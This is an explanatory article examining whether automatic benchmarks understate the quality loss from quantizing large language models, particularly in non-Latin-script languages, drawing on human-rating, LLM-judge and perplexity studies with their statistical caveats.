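# Why automatic metrics understate model degradation in non-Latin-script languages

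## What does it mean for a model to get worse, and how is that checked?

Developers often change large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after their main training ends. They compress the models to run on cheaper hardware or train them further for a particular job, and either step can make a model worse. Degradation means a loss of quality or safety compared with the same model before the change, so a model that always wrote poor Amharic has not degraded in Amharic. Developers usually check for degradation with automatic tests. Since 2024, researchers have asked whether those tests understate the damage, particularly in languages that use a non-Latin script, such as Japanese or Arabic.

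The chipmaker NVIDIA followed the usual procedure in June 2026 with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 1,121 gigabytes. NVIDIA cut this to 352.3 gigabytes by storing most of the weights in 4 bits, as it describes in an engineering post. On the model card, the page that documents the release, NVIDIA (2026) lists the compressed version's scores beside those of the 16-bit original. Some of the 17 headline percentages rose and others fell. The largest drop was 3.2 points, and the average drop was 0.7 points. NVIDIA released both versions on the same day.

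Nemotron 3 Ultra supports ten languages, four of which (Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Chinese) use non-Latin scripts. The comparison of its 16-bit and 4-bit versions has no separate score for any human language other than English, and its one row with "multilingual" in the name covers programming languages. NVIDIA (2026) reports two multilingual scores on the 16-bit version's card, 83.0 on exam questions averaged over the ten languages and 83.7 on translation out of English, but the comparison gives no corresponding scores for the 4-bit version.

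NVIDIA's engineers also used benchmarks to decide how much to compress the model. They compared five versions, averaging from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per weight, and chose 5.03 because the score on a long-document test rose by 2.4 points up to that level and then leveled off. A choice made this way doesn't account for losses that none of the benchmarks detect.

Reassuring results like this are common. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) tested popular compression formats on a broad set of automatic benchmarks and found average losses of 1–3% per task with 8-bit integers and about the same with 4-bit weights.

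### How compression changes a model

NVIDIA's method belongs to a family called quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The simplest scheme, as Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, set it out, takes a block of weights and replaces each one with a whole number:

scale = largest absolute weight / (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored number = weight / scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

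N is the number of bits. To use the weight again, the computer multiplies the stored number by the scale, but this doesn't recover what the rounding removed.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70 and another weight is 0.23. At 8 bits, the scale is 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055. Dividing 0.23 by the scale gives 41.7, which rounds to 42, and multiplying back gives 0.2315, an error of less than 1%. At 4 bits, the scale is 0.70 / 7, or 0.10. Dividing 0.23 by this scale gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, and multiplying back gives 0.20, an error of 13%. A weight of 0.04 in the same block would be almost unchanged at 8 bits but would become zero at 4 bits.

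A single large weight increases the rounding error for all the weights that share its scale. If the largest weight were 2.1, the 4-bit scale would be 0.30, and every weight smaller than 0.15 would round to zero. Developers therefore usually give each column, or each group of 128 weights, its own scale. Some schemes also round the activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text. W4 means 4-bit weights, and W8A8 means 8-bit weights and activations. The usual comparison is with the FP16 baseline, the same model with everything at 16 bits.

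More careful methods are designed to limit the damage. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error so far. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the activations to identify the roughly 1% of weights that matter most, then protects them by scaling them up before rounding. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shifts extreme values from the activations into the weights so that both fit into 8 bits.

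All of these methods depend on calibration data, a small sample of text that developers run through the model to see how large its internal values get. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) reports that this sample is typically English only. To calibrate a 4-bit version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) used English news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail together with a set of multi-turn conversations.

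Quantization is only one of the changes that can degrade a model. Pruning deletes weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Fine-tuning continues training on new data and can erode abilities that the new data does not exercise. Some multilingual work covers these changes too. Marchisio and colleagues, for example, cite a 2021 study in which pruned translation models maintained their performance on frequent sentences but did worse on infrequent ones. But most of the multilingual evidence concerns quantization, and those findings may not apply to the other changes.

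### How developers look for a loss

An automatic benchmark is a fixed test that a program scores. Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere used several that are common in this literature. MMLU consists of more than 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, which they translated into nine languages with Google Translate. The program checks which option the model chose. MGSM consists of math word problems translated by people, and the program checks the model's answer.

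Translation has no single right answer, so the program compares the model's output with a human reference translation. The standard measure, BLEU, counts how many words and short sequences of up to four words they share, and lowers the score for output that is too short. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", five of the six words match, and three of the five word pairs. An accurate translation that is worded very differently from the reference can score close to zero.

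Other tests check whether a model answers in the right language. A language-identification program labels each line of an answer, and the score is the share of answers with every line in the language the user wanted. The score doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense, so a nonsensical Arabic answer passes as long as the program recognizes it as Arabic.

Perplexity needs no questions. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

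perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Frantar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.34 for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-weight model, at 16 bits. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised that to 10.54, worse than the uncompressed 13-billion-weight model from the same family, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. These scores are comparable because they use the same text and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Perplexities in two different languages are not directly comparable.

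None of these checks grades the free-form answers people ask chatbots for. For that, developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual work, calls this the dominant way to evaluate many kinds of generated text, though mostly in English. An LLM judge is cheap and fast, but it has known biases, including sensitivity to which answer comes first and a preference for longer answers. A reward model is similar but less flexible. It gives each answer a single number that predicts human preference, and the answer with the higher number wins.

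The most expensive check is to have people judge the model's answers. Marchisio and colleagues showed native-level speakers a prompt with two answers in shuffled order, one from the FP16 baseline and one from a quantized version. The raters scored both answers on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly.

That procedure combines two kinds of judgment. In a pointwise judgment, a rater scores one answer on its own, such as giving a Korean summary 4 out of 5. In a pairwise judgment, the rater picks the better of two Korean summaries of the same article. Pairwise judgments can pick up small differences that a coarse scale would miss, since two answers may both deserve a 4 even though one is better. But they don't show how good either answer is, because the rater still picks a winner when both are bad.

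Pairwise results usually appear as a win rate, the share of prompts on which raters or judges prefer one model's answer. If they prefer the quantized model's answer on 63 of 150 prompts, its win rate is 42%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Researchers compare losses across tests with different scales by converting them to relative change, which is the changed model's score minus the baseline's, divided by the baseline's. Neural Magic's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2024), a 4-bit version of a small model from Meta, scored 47.14 on MMLU in Hindi against 50.10 for the original, a relative change of −5.9%. On the same test, the relative change was about −3% in Spanish and −2% in English. For win rates, the baseline is 50%, so a win rate of 42% becomes (42 − 50) / 50, or −16%.

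Benchmark and win-rate figures should be compared with caution because they measure different things, even though both use the same formula. The −5.9% in Hindi means that the model lost about a seventeenth of its former score. The −16% means that raters chose the quantized answer somewhat less often than the original, regardless of how large the difference in quality was. If every quantized answer were only slightly worse and the raters noticed each time, the win rate would be 0% and the relative change −100%.

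### Script, resources and distance from English

"Non-Latin-script language" is a convenient label, but languages also differ in other ways, and script may not be the difference that affects a model.

Japanese uses a non-Latin script and is well resourced, meaning that plenty of Japanese text is available for training. In mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, Marchisio and colleagues count 164 gigabytes of Japanese, compared with 162 of Italian and 26 of Korean. Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and neighboring countries, uses a Latin alphabet with some added marks, but little Yoruba text is available for training. Yoruba should therefore suffer more than Japanese if compression does most harm where training text is scarce, and less if the harm depends mainly on script.

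Languages also vary in linguistic distance, which is how much their grammar and vocabulary differ from those of English. Japanese is unrelated to English and puts its verbs at the end of the sentence. Yoruba is also unrelated, but its basic word order resembles that of English. Hindi has a non-Latin script but belongs to the same Indo-European family as English.

Studies often cannot separate the effect of script from the effects of other language properties. In their main comparison, Marchisio and colleagues set five Latin-script languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) against four written in other scripts (Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese). The groups also differ in language family, since only the first five languages are Indo-European. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the script, the distance from English, or the amount of training text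 in each language.

### Two claims

Discussions of this subject often conflate two claims. The first is that when a developer changes a model, its performance drops more in some languages, including those written in non-Latin scripts. The second is that automatic metrics miss a larger share of the drop in those languages.

The claim that non-Latin-script languages lose more quality and the claim that benchmarks miss a larger share of their loss can each be true without the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that human ratings and benchmarks used the same scale. If raters found a 10% loss in Japanese and a 4% loss in Spanish, while benchmarks showed 5% and 2%, Japanese would have lost more, but benchmarks would have missed half the loss in both languages, so only the first claim would hold. If raters found a 10% loss in both languages, while benchmarks showed 1% in Japanese and 8% in Spanish,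 only the second would hold.

The claim about hidden losses is much less well established, largely because it is harder to test. The claim about larger losses can be tested by running a benchmark in many languages before and after compression and comparing how far the scores fall. Showing that benchmarks miss more of the loss in Japanese than in Spanish also requires a trustworthy second measure in both languages, which in practice means human ratings. If benchmarks do miss more in Japanese, they also understate the gap between Japanese and Spanish. Marchisio and colleagues collected human ratings in five languages, of which two, Japanese and Korean, use a non-Latin script.

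## How large was the gap between automatic scores and human raters?

The main evidence that benchmarks understate losses comes from human ratings that Marchisio and colleagues published in November 2024. After they compressed one of Cohere's models to 4 bits, its average score on automatic benchmarks in Japanese fell by 1.7%, but people who compared its answers before and after compression reported a drop of 16.0%. In French, the benchmark average fell by 0.3%, and raters reported a drop of 16.6%.

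The gap between automatic scores and human ratings was just as large in French as in Japanese, even though French uses the Latin alphabet and has about twice as much text in the mC4 web collection. The paper's abstract gives only the pair of figures for Japanese, next to a finding that compression hurts non-Latin-script languages most, so a reader could easily conclude that the benchmarks failed because the language was Japanese.

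### What the raters compared

Human raters evaluated only Command R+, a model with 103 billion weights. The study tested its three smaller models only with automatic metrics. The raters judged three compressed versions of Command R+. One had 8-bit weights, one had 8-bit weights and activations and used SmoothQuant, and one had 4-bit weights rounded with GPTQ, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. The headline figures come from the 4-bit version. The researchers calibrated both GPTQ and SmoothQuant on 128 English samples.

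The prompts came from two sets, 150 from each. Cohere designed the first, an internal set, to be more complex than public benchmarks. Human translators worked from the same English originals for each language, so all raters judged answers to the same requests. The second set came from Aya Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions machine-translated from English. People corrected the French and Spanish translations but only filtered the Japanese and Korean prompts, removing those that depended on particular cultural or geographic knowledge. The French and Spanish prompts may therefore have read more naturally than the Japanese and Korean ones.

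Raters worked in French, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and English. Testing three compressed versions on two prompt sets in each language gave 30 separate results from about 4,500 comparisons. Raters saw each pair in shuffled order and could call a tie, though the researchers encouraged them not to. The published win rates are based only on these preferences, not the five-point scores. Ties seem to count as half a win, since the French win rate of 41.7% works out to 62.5 wins in 150.

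The researchers also gave the same pairs of answers, except the English ones, to two automated judges, GPT-4 Turbo and a multilingual reward model. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo, in English, to give the ranking that most humans would give. Since the people and both automated judges rated the same answers, any disagreement between them comes from the judging.

### Results on the hard prompts

The table compares the 4-bit version with the FP16 baseline. The last three columns give the relative change in win rate on the internal prompts.

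| Language | Benchmark average | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | −10.5% | −17.0% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | −4.6% | −16.6% | +2.0% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | −15.3% | 0.0% |
| Korean | −0.6% | −4.6% | −5.8% | −15.6% |
| English | −2.0% | −7.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Average without English | not comparable | −10.5% | −12.1% | −7.7% |

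The benchmark averages combine exam questions, math problems, translation and answering in the right language, except that Korean has no math test and English has no translation test.

In all five languages, raters preferred the original model overall, and by more than the benchmark average would suggest. But the human results don't divide by script. French and Japanese had large drops, while Spanish and Korean had the same small drop. The average change was −10.6% for the two Latin-script languages and −10.3% for Japanese and Korean.

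The languages with the largest losses also differed by judge: French and Japanese for human raters, Spanish and Japanese for GPT-4, and French and Korean for the reward model. The reward model's scores showed no loss in Japanese, the language mentioned in the paper's abstract.

### What a 16% drop in win rate means

The Japanese figure of −16% is the win rate (42% of prompts) minus the loss rate (58%), not a 16% fall in quality.

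Very different patterns of damage can produce that number. The two versions may have done equally well on 84 prompts in 100, which raters split evenly, while the compressed version gave a plainly wrong answer on the other 16. Or most of the compressed version's answers may have been slightly clumsier, and raters noticed often enough to produce the same number.

Treating each benchmark question as a contest between the two versions puts the results on the same scale as the human ratings. If only one version answers correctly, it wins; otherwise, they tie. On the translated MMLU exam, the average score of Command R+ in nine languages fell from 66.7% to 65.7% after 4-bit compression. That is a net loss of one question in 100, still far smaller than the net loss of about 10 prompts in 100 in the human ratings.

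Part of the remaining gap comes from how the two methods treat small differences. Two versions of the model tie on an exam question whenever they choose the same option, even if one would have explained its choice badly. Raters comparing two long answers were encouraged to pick a winner, and a slightly awkward phrase could decide which one they picked.

Marchisio and colleagues collected five-point ratings but published only win rates, so a reader can't tell whether the Japanese answers fell from, say, 4.2 to 4.1 or from 4.2 to 3.5. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like models sound in many languages, reports both preferences and average ratings. Its raters in ten languages compared a small model before and after further training, and the model's average rating rose from 3.31 to 3.67.

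### How much chance could explain

With 150 prompts, a win rate can stray well away from 50% by luck. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but it's easy to estimate one for Japanese. If the 150 comparisons were independent and each ended in a win or a loss, then:

standard error = √(0.42 × 0.58 / 150) = 0.040

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.040 = 0.079

The compressed model's win rate is 42%, with a range of roughly 34% to 50%. Relative to an even split, that is a change of between −32% and almost zero. If raters had no real preference, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would still occur about 6% of the time. The compressed model won about 63 prompts and lost 87, so the split would have been even if 12 of those losses had been wins.

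The French result is very slightly stronger, with a range of about 34% to just under 50%. In Spanish and Korean, the win rate was 47.7%, with a range of about 40% to 56%. These two results are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss as large as the one in Japanese. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, warns against treating a difference that isn't statistically significant as proof that two versions are equivalent, which would be an easy mistake to make with the small Spanish and Korean drops.

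The actual uncertainty could be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests. Ties reduce the random variation somewhat, but differences between raters increase it, because one person may care about tone and another about completeness. The paper doesn't report how many people rated each language or how often two raters agreed on the same pair. If one person did all the Japanese ratings, the result partly reflects that person's taste, which the 8-point margin doesn't account for.

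The 8-bit results are a check on these estimates. Storing weights in 8 bits introduces very little rounding error, and the benchmark average for 8-bit Command R+ fell by just 0.2%, but its human results ranged from −12.0% (Korean, hard prompts) to +12.0% (Japanese, Dolly prompts). It's hard to see why compression would harm Korean and improve Japanese by the same amount. Across the ten 8-bit results (five languages and two prompt sets), the typical distance from a 50% win rate was 3.5 points. Flipping a coin 150 times for each result would give a typical distance of 4.1 points.

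Using the 8-bit version this way assumes that its answers were about as good as the original's, which benchmarks alone can't establish. Separate evidence makes the assumption reasonable. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a 16-bit model to recognize text from its own compressed copies. Given pairs of texts, the model identified 4-bit output more often than chance but couldn't distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit output.

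Raters' scores could therefore rise or fall by 12% even when a version had little or nothing wrong with it. A 16% drop in one language is only slightly larger.

The evidence for a loss is stronger when the languages are combined. On the hard prompts, the 4-bit version won about 338 of 750 comparisons across the five languages, or 45%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. All five languages used the same prompts, so the comparisons aren't fully independent and the true margin is probably wider. Even so, the combined result suggests that 4-bit compression made the answers to hard prompts somewhat less appealing.

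The differences between languages could be due to chance. If the true win rate had been 45% in every language, chance would typically have moved each result by about 4 points, and the five results differ from their average by about 3. A uniform loss in all five languages, including English, would explain the human ratings on the hard prompts without any effect of script.

### Results on the easier prompts

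The Dolly prompts give a second reading of the same 4-bit version.

| Language | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −9.4% | −7.4% | −2.7% |
| Spanish | −1.4% | −4.0% | +4.7% |
| Japanese | +2.6% | −15.3% | −15.3% |
| Korean | −8.0% | −11.3% | −5.3% |
| English | −10.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Average without English | −4.1% | −9.5% | −4.7% |

Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed model on these prompts, while GPT-4's and the reward model's scores for the same answers both showed a 15.3% drop. On the hard prompts, human ratings and GPT-4's scores agreed for Japanese, while the reward model's scores showed no difference.

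Marchisio and colleagues expected compression to do more damage on difficult prompts, and the averages fit. Across the three compressed versions, the average human-rated drop outside English was 5.7% on the hard prompts and 2.4% on Dolly. Difficulty might therefore explain why the Japanese loss disappeared. The researchers also suggest that the judges' results on Dolly may be uneven because both versions write similar answers to easy prompts, which makes the choice between them noisier. But the change in Japanese could also be due to chance, since the two win rates, 42.0% and 51.3%, each have a margin of error of about 8 points.

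Combining the two prompt sets gives 300 comparisons per language and changes the order of the languages. The relative change is −13.0% in French, −8.7% in English, −6.7% in Japanese, −6.3% in Korean and −3.0% in Spanish. These differences are also within the range of chance, so they don't show that French is especially fragile. But anyone who cites the Japanese raters as evidence that non-Latin-script languages are especially harmed has to explain why the same study's French and English raters reported more harm over all the prompts.

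### The automated judges also found a loss

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics severely underestimate the damage, but by "automatic metrics" they mean benchmarks. GPT-4's ratings are also automatic, and on the hard prompts they showed an average drop of 12.1% outside English, slightly more than the 10.5% that human raters reported.

The human ratings differ from the benchmarks in two ways. People did the judging, and the model was writing open-ended answers to difficult requests. GPT-4 judged the same answers and found a similar average loss, so much of the gap seems to come from the kind of task and from comparing answers side by side. A developer who had used GPT-4 as a judge, with no human raters, would have seen a warning.

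The next table shows the average change outside English for four compressed versions. The benchmark column covers nine languages, and the other columns cover the hard prompts in four languages. The last row shows a cruder 4-bit version that uses one scale for each column of weights. The human raters didn't evaluate this version.

| Version | Benchmarks | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | Reward model |
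|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | −0.2% | −2.8% | −1.8% | +1.6% |
| 8-bit weights and activations, with SmoothQuant | −0.5% | −3.7% | −4.1% | −0.3% |
| 4-bit weights, grouped scales | −0.9% | −10.5% | −12.1% | −7.7% |
| 4-bit weights, one scale per column | −2.5% | not tested | −25.9% | −21.2% |

The benchmarks detected the damage, and every measure ranks the versions in the same order, so a developer could have used the benchmarks to choose among these versions. The risk is that a developer would treat a fall of 0.9% as negligible and release the 4-bit version without looking at its answers.

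The judges were much less reliable for individual languages. For French on the hard prompts, GPT-4's scores fell 18.4% for the 8-bit version with SmoothQuant but only 10.5% for the 4-bit version, although the 8-bit version should be the milder change. In Spanish, its scores for the 4-bit version fell 16.6%, more than three times the drop in human ratings. For the crudest version, GPT-4's scores fell more on average in the Latin-script languages (31.6%) than in Japanese and Korean (20.2%), while the reward model's scores fell less (18.7% against 23.8%).

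Some later evidence also suggests that LLM judges can compare pairs of answers well outside English. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers that an LLM judge had also compared. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same winner 88–93% of the time. That experiment measured how helpful models were after safety training, and agreement may be lower when two answers differ only because of compression.

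### What the ratings can support

Marchisio and colleagues have a good case for their broadest conclusion, that compression does more damage than benchmark averages suggest. Raters preferred the original model on the hard prompts in all five languages. Outside English, their average preference for it grew as compression became more severe, as did the preferences measured with GPT-4 and the reward model. For the crudest 4-bit version, those two automated measures showed losses of more than 20%, while the benchmarks fell by 2.5%. All of that agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer could reasonably take it as a reason to check open-ended answers before releasing a 4-bit model.

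The evidence for the exact size of the gap is much weaker. Dividing the human-rated loss in Japanese (16.0%) by the benchmark loss (1.7%) suggests that benchmarks understated the loss more than ninefold, but the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 32%. The two figures also come from different tasks and register small differences differently. The same division in French gives a factor of 55, mostly because the benchmark loss is so close to zero.

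The human ratings don't support the claim that benchmarks hide more of the loss in non-Latin-script languages. The gap in French is at least as large as in Japanese, and the gaps in Spanish and Korean are both about 4 points. But the ratings can't rule out a difference. With 300 comparisons in each pair of languages, the margin of error on the difference between their win rates is about 8 points, so a moderate effect of script in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

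The paper's conclusion is more careful than its abstract, specifying that non-Latin-script languages suffered more "on automatic benchmarks". The evidence for that difference comes from test scores. Human raters found more harm than the scores showed, but the average loss they found was about the same for Latin-script and non-Latin-script languages. Kaplan summarizes the paper as finding that compression harms non-Latin-script languages most and that automatic metrics understate the harm. Both claims are fair, but together they can leave the impression that raters confirmed the difference between scripts.

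### The lack of a replication

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment, in which people compared a compressed model's answers with its baseline's in several languages. The figures are still based on one model from 2024.

Kaplan comes closest, but uses an LLM judge instead of people. The test covered 220 prompts in five subject areas, one of them Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored each answer separately on a seven-point scale. Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice per prompt to measure how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed. The average difference between the two samples was −0.05 points, close to the expected zero. For Command R+, the 8-bit results provide only a rough version of this check.

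A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Command R+, showed no measurable loss in English prose or in Chinese. At 3 bits, the model lost 0.5 points in English prose and 0.9 in Chinese. Kaplan sees the same ordering of languages here that Marchisio's group reported. But each figure has a margin of about 0.3 points, so the difference between them is barely distinguishable from chance. The model lost 1.1 points on multi-step math problems, more than it lost in Chinese.

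The 4-bit result doesn't necessarily conflict with the human ratings of Command R+. Two answers from Kaplan's unmodified model to the same prompt typically differed by about 0.9 points. If scores for Command R+ varied as much and followed a bell curve, a 42% win rate would correspond to an average loss of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. Kaplan's test could not reliably detect a loss that small in a single subject area. The conversion is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it shows how a "16% drop" could be a modest change in quality.

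Machine translation researchers have run two public competitions on compression, both scored by programs. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gaido, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which compared 4-bit versions of Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B with the original. With the better 4-bit format, the quality score stayed at 25.4 for English to Arabic and rose from 44.5 to 44.6 for Japanese to Chinese. The organizers also counted output lines at least twice as long as the source text, a sign that the model had invented material. The original produced 83 such lines, the better 4-bit format 103, and another 4-bit format 153, although that last format's quality scores fell by no more than a point. No human raters scored the translations, so it's unclear how much readers would have minded.

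*UniComp* (2026), a broad comparison of pruning, quantization and distillation, uses multiple-choice exam scores rather than native speakers' ratings for its breakdown by language. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated 72 answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. They found unnatural wording and English-like syntax that automatic metrics had missed. An LLM scored one answer 10.4 out of 12, while a native reader gave it 3. The study compares different models, so it can't show whether metrics miss a change within a single model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares a 4-bit model with its baseline, but its human labels concern harmful replies and all come from the author.

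The second translation competition, in 2026, used Google's Gemma 3 12B and included translation from English into Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) report in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* that any change in the 4-bit versions' automatic scores was within the noise. They caution that developers can game this kind of metric, which estimates quality without a reference translation, and recommend that future competitions add scores from people or LLM judges.

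## Do non-Latin-script languages lose more when a model is compressed?

Non-Latin-script languages usually lose more on automatic tests when a model is compressed, but the gap is often small, and script is probably not its main cause. More likely causes are that some languages have little training text and that developers often calibrate compression on English alone. Human raters of Command R+ found no difference by script, so the evidence for larger losses comes almost entirely from benchmark scores and perplexity.

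### Scores in individual languages

Marchisio and colleagues found that, on benchmarks other than math, the crudest 4-bit version of Command R+ lost an average of 0.7% in the five Latin-script languages and 1.9% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The 4-bit version with grouped scales lost only 0.4% and 0.7%, respectively.

On math problems, by contrast, the main divide was between English and every other language, and script made little further difference. After 4-bit compression, Cohere's smaller Command R lost 2.2% of its math score in English, an average of 12.2% in German, Spanish and French, and an average of 14.4% in Japanese and Chinese. The German drop (16.7%) was almost as large as the Chinese one (17.3%) and larger than the Japanese one (11.5%).

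The researchers tested more languages with Aya 23, another Cohere family, on a multiple-choice reading test called Belebele. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-weight model's scores fell by an average of 8.1% in 12 Latin-script languages and 9.1% in nine non-Latin-script languages. Korean accounts for the whole gap, because its score fell by 17.1%, from 61.7 to 51.1, while the other eight also averaged an 8.1% drop. The second-largest drop was in Turkish (13.8%), which uses the Latin alphabet, while Arabic lost 5.6%, the same as French.

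The benchmarks showed the larger losses in all these cases. A 17.1% drop in Korean may understate the damage, but a developer who looked at the Korean score would have seen a problem.

### Small models at low precision

The differences are larger in small models, which developers compress heavily to fit on phones and laptops. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, used GPTQ to compress two 3-billion-weight models to 3 bits, calibrating on 128 English samples. The table shows each compressed model's perplexity divided by the original's, so 2 means perplexity doubled.

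| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

Every non-Latin-script language did worse than French and Spanish on both models. Thomas reports in the abstract that the damage outside English is two to four times the damage in English, but the ratios in the table are only 1.2 to 3.2 times the English ratio. Each ratio comes from just 32 text samples.

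Exam scores from the same models are less one-sided. On GlobalMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, the compressed Qwen model lost 22.9 points in English (from 64.7% to 41.8%), 21.4 in Japanese and 21.9 in Korean. Relative to the original scores, the losses were 35% in English, 41% in Japanese and 44% in Korean. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and the model lost 58% of its margin over guessing in English, 79% in Japanese and 88% in Korean. Whether Japanese lost more than English depends on the scale used. The compressed Llama model lost fewer points in Japanese than in English (11.2 against 15.6), but about the same share of its original score in both languages.

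### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

Thomas then tried to repair the models by adding a small trained correction to each layer, with a separate set for each language. Each set increased the number of weights by 0.12% and took 256 texts and less than 20 minutes to train. Thomas reports that the corrections closed 70–83% of the perplexity gap for non-Latin-script languages, except for Russian on Qwen, where they closed 57%. Across all eight languages other than English, they closed 28% of the accuracy gap on Qwen and 17% on Llama.

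Llama recovered more of its perplexity than Qwen (69% against 64%) but less of its accuracy. Thomas attributes this to where the compression errors occur. In Llama, the worst errors are in layers 7–14 of 28, so the many later layers receive corrupted values. In Qwen, they are in layers 18–30 of 36, closer to the output, where a local correction helps more. As a check, Thomas corrected only the first half of Llama's layers. Perplexity recovery rose by 10 points on the four languages tested, but accuracy recovery fell from 17% to 9.5%.

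Thomas trained the corrections on samples from the same web collections as the test texts, so some of the drop in perplexity may come from the model getting better at predicting that kind of text rather than from repaired damage. A fourfold rise in Arabic perplexity is a sign of serious damage, but it doesn't show that the model lost four times as much ability in Arabic.

### Results from other small studies

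In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested two small models from Google's Gemma 4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Soualhi compressed them with NF4, a 4-bit method that needs no calibration text, so English calibration can't explain the losses. On an exam with ten options per question, average scores across the four models fell most in Swahili (7.4 points), which uses the Latin alphabet. Russian lost 6.7 points, Arabic and Japanese about 5.6 each, Chinese 4.1, Yoruba 3.9, English 3.6 and Hindi 2.7.

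The small average drop in Hindi is misleading because the two Qwen models scored only 1.0% and 3.6% before compression, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so their scores could barely fall further. Results also varied widely between models. Arabic scores fell by 11.4 points in the larger Gemma model and 0.7 in the smaller one, while Russian scores fell by 16.1 points in the smaller Qwen model and rose by 1.6 in the larger one. Soualhi concludes that compression does not penalize non-Latin scripts uniformly and that each model's weak points depend on its training and tokenizer.

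*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compared three models with their 8-bit versions. Qwen2.5-7B's exam score rose from 44.0% to 44.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 35.8% to 33.3%. The study has no English results, so it adds little to the comparison between languages.

The study's most striking figure, a 57% loss on commonsense questions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, seems more likely to come from a mismatched or faulty file than from compression. The compressed file's name includes "ShiningValiant3", which the original's doesn't, so it may be a different, further-trained model. The compressed model scored within two points of guessing on all five tests, whereas 8-bit compression barely affected the other two models.

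### Script or training data?

Many non-Latin-script languages also have less text available for training. The next table lists the nine languages Marchisio and colleagues tested on Command R+, ordered by how much text each has in the mC4 web collection. The last column gives the relative change for the crudest 4-bit version.

| Language | Latin script? | Text in mC4 (GB) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
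| Spanish | Yes | 433 | +0.1% |
| German | Yes | 347 | −0.6% |
| French | Yes | 318 | −0.8% |
| Japanese | No | 164 | −1.4% |
| Italian | Yes | 162 | −1.2% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 146 | −0.8% |
| Arabic | No | 57 | −1.0% |
| Chinese | No | 39 | −2.3% |
| Korean | No | 26 | −2.9% |

The three languages with the least text all use non-Latin scripts, and the three with the most all use the Latin alphabet. Japanese and Italian have almost the same amount of text and had similar losses. Arabic has about a third as much text as Italian but lost slightly less.

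Marchisio and colleagues measured how closely losses followed data size using R², the share of the variation in losses that a straight-line relationship with data size accounts for. It rose from 0.24 for the 8-bit version to 0.63 for the crudest 4-bit one. The 8-bit figure may be low only because there was little variation to explain, since no language lost more than 0.4%. Sorting the nine languages by script alone accounts for about 0.52 of the variation at 4 bits, so script and data size fit these results almost equally well. The data sizes are also approximate, because Cohere hasn't published what it trained the model on.

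Poorly resourced languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Zulu and Yoruba, are a better test. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, compressed five models and scored their translations with COMET, a trained model that estimates translation quality. The best 2-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 8.8 points when translating from English into Zulu, compared with 4.4 for Malayalam, 2.0 for Bengali, 1.9 for Polish, 1.4 for Japanese and 1.2 for French.

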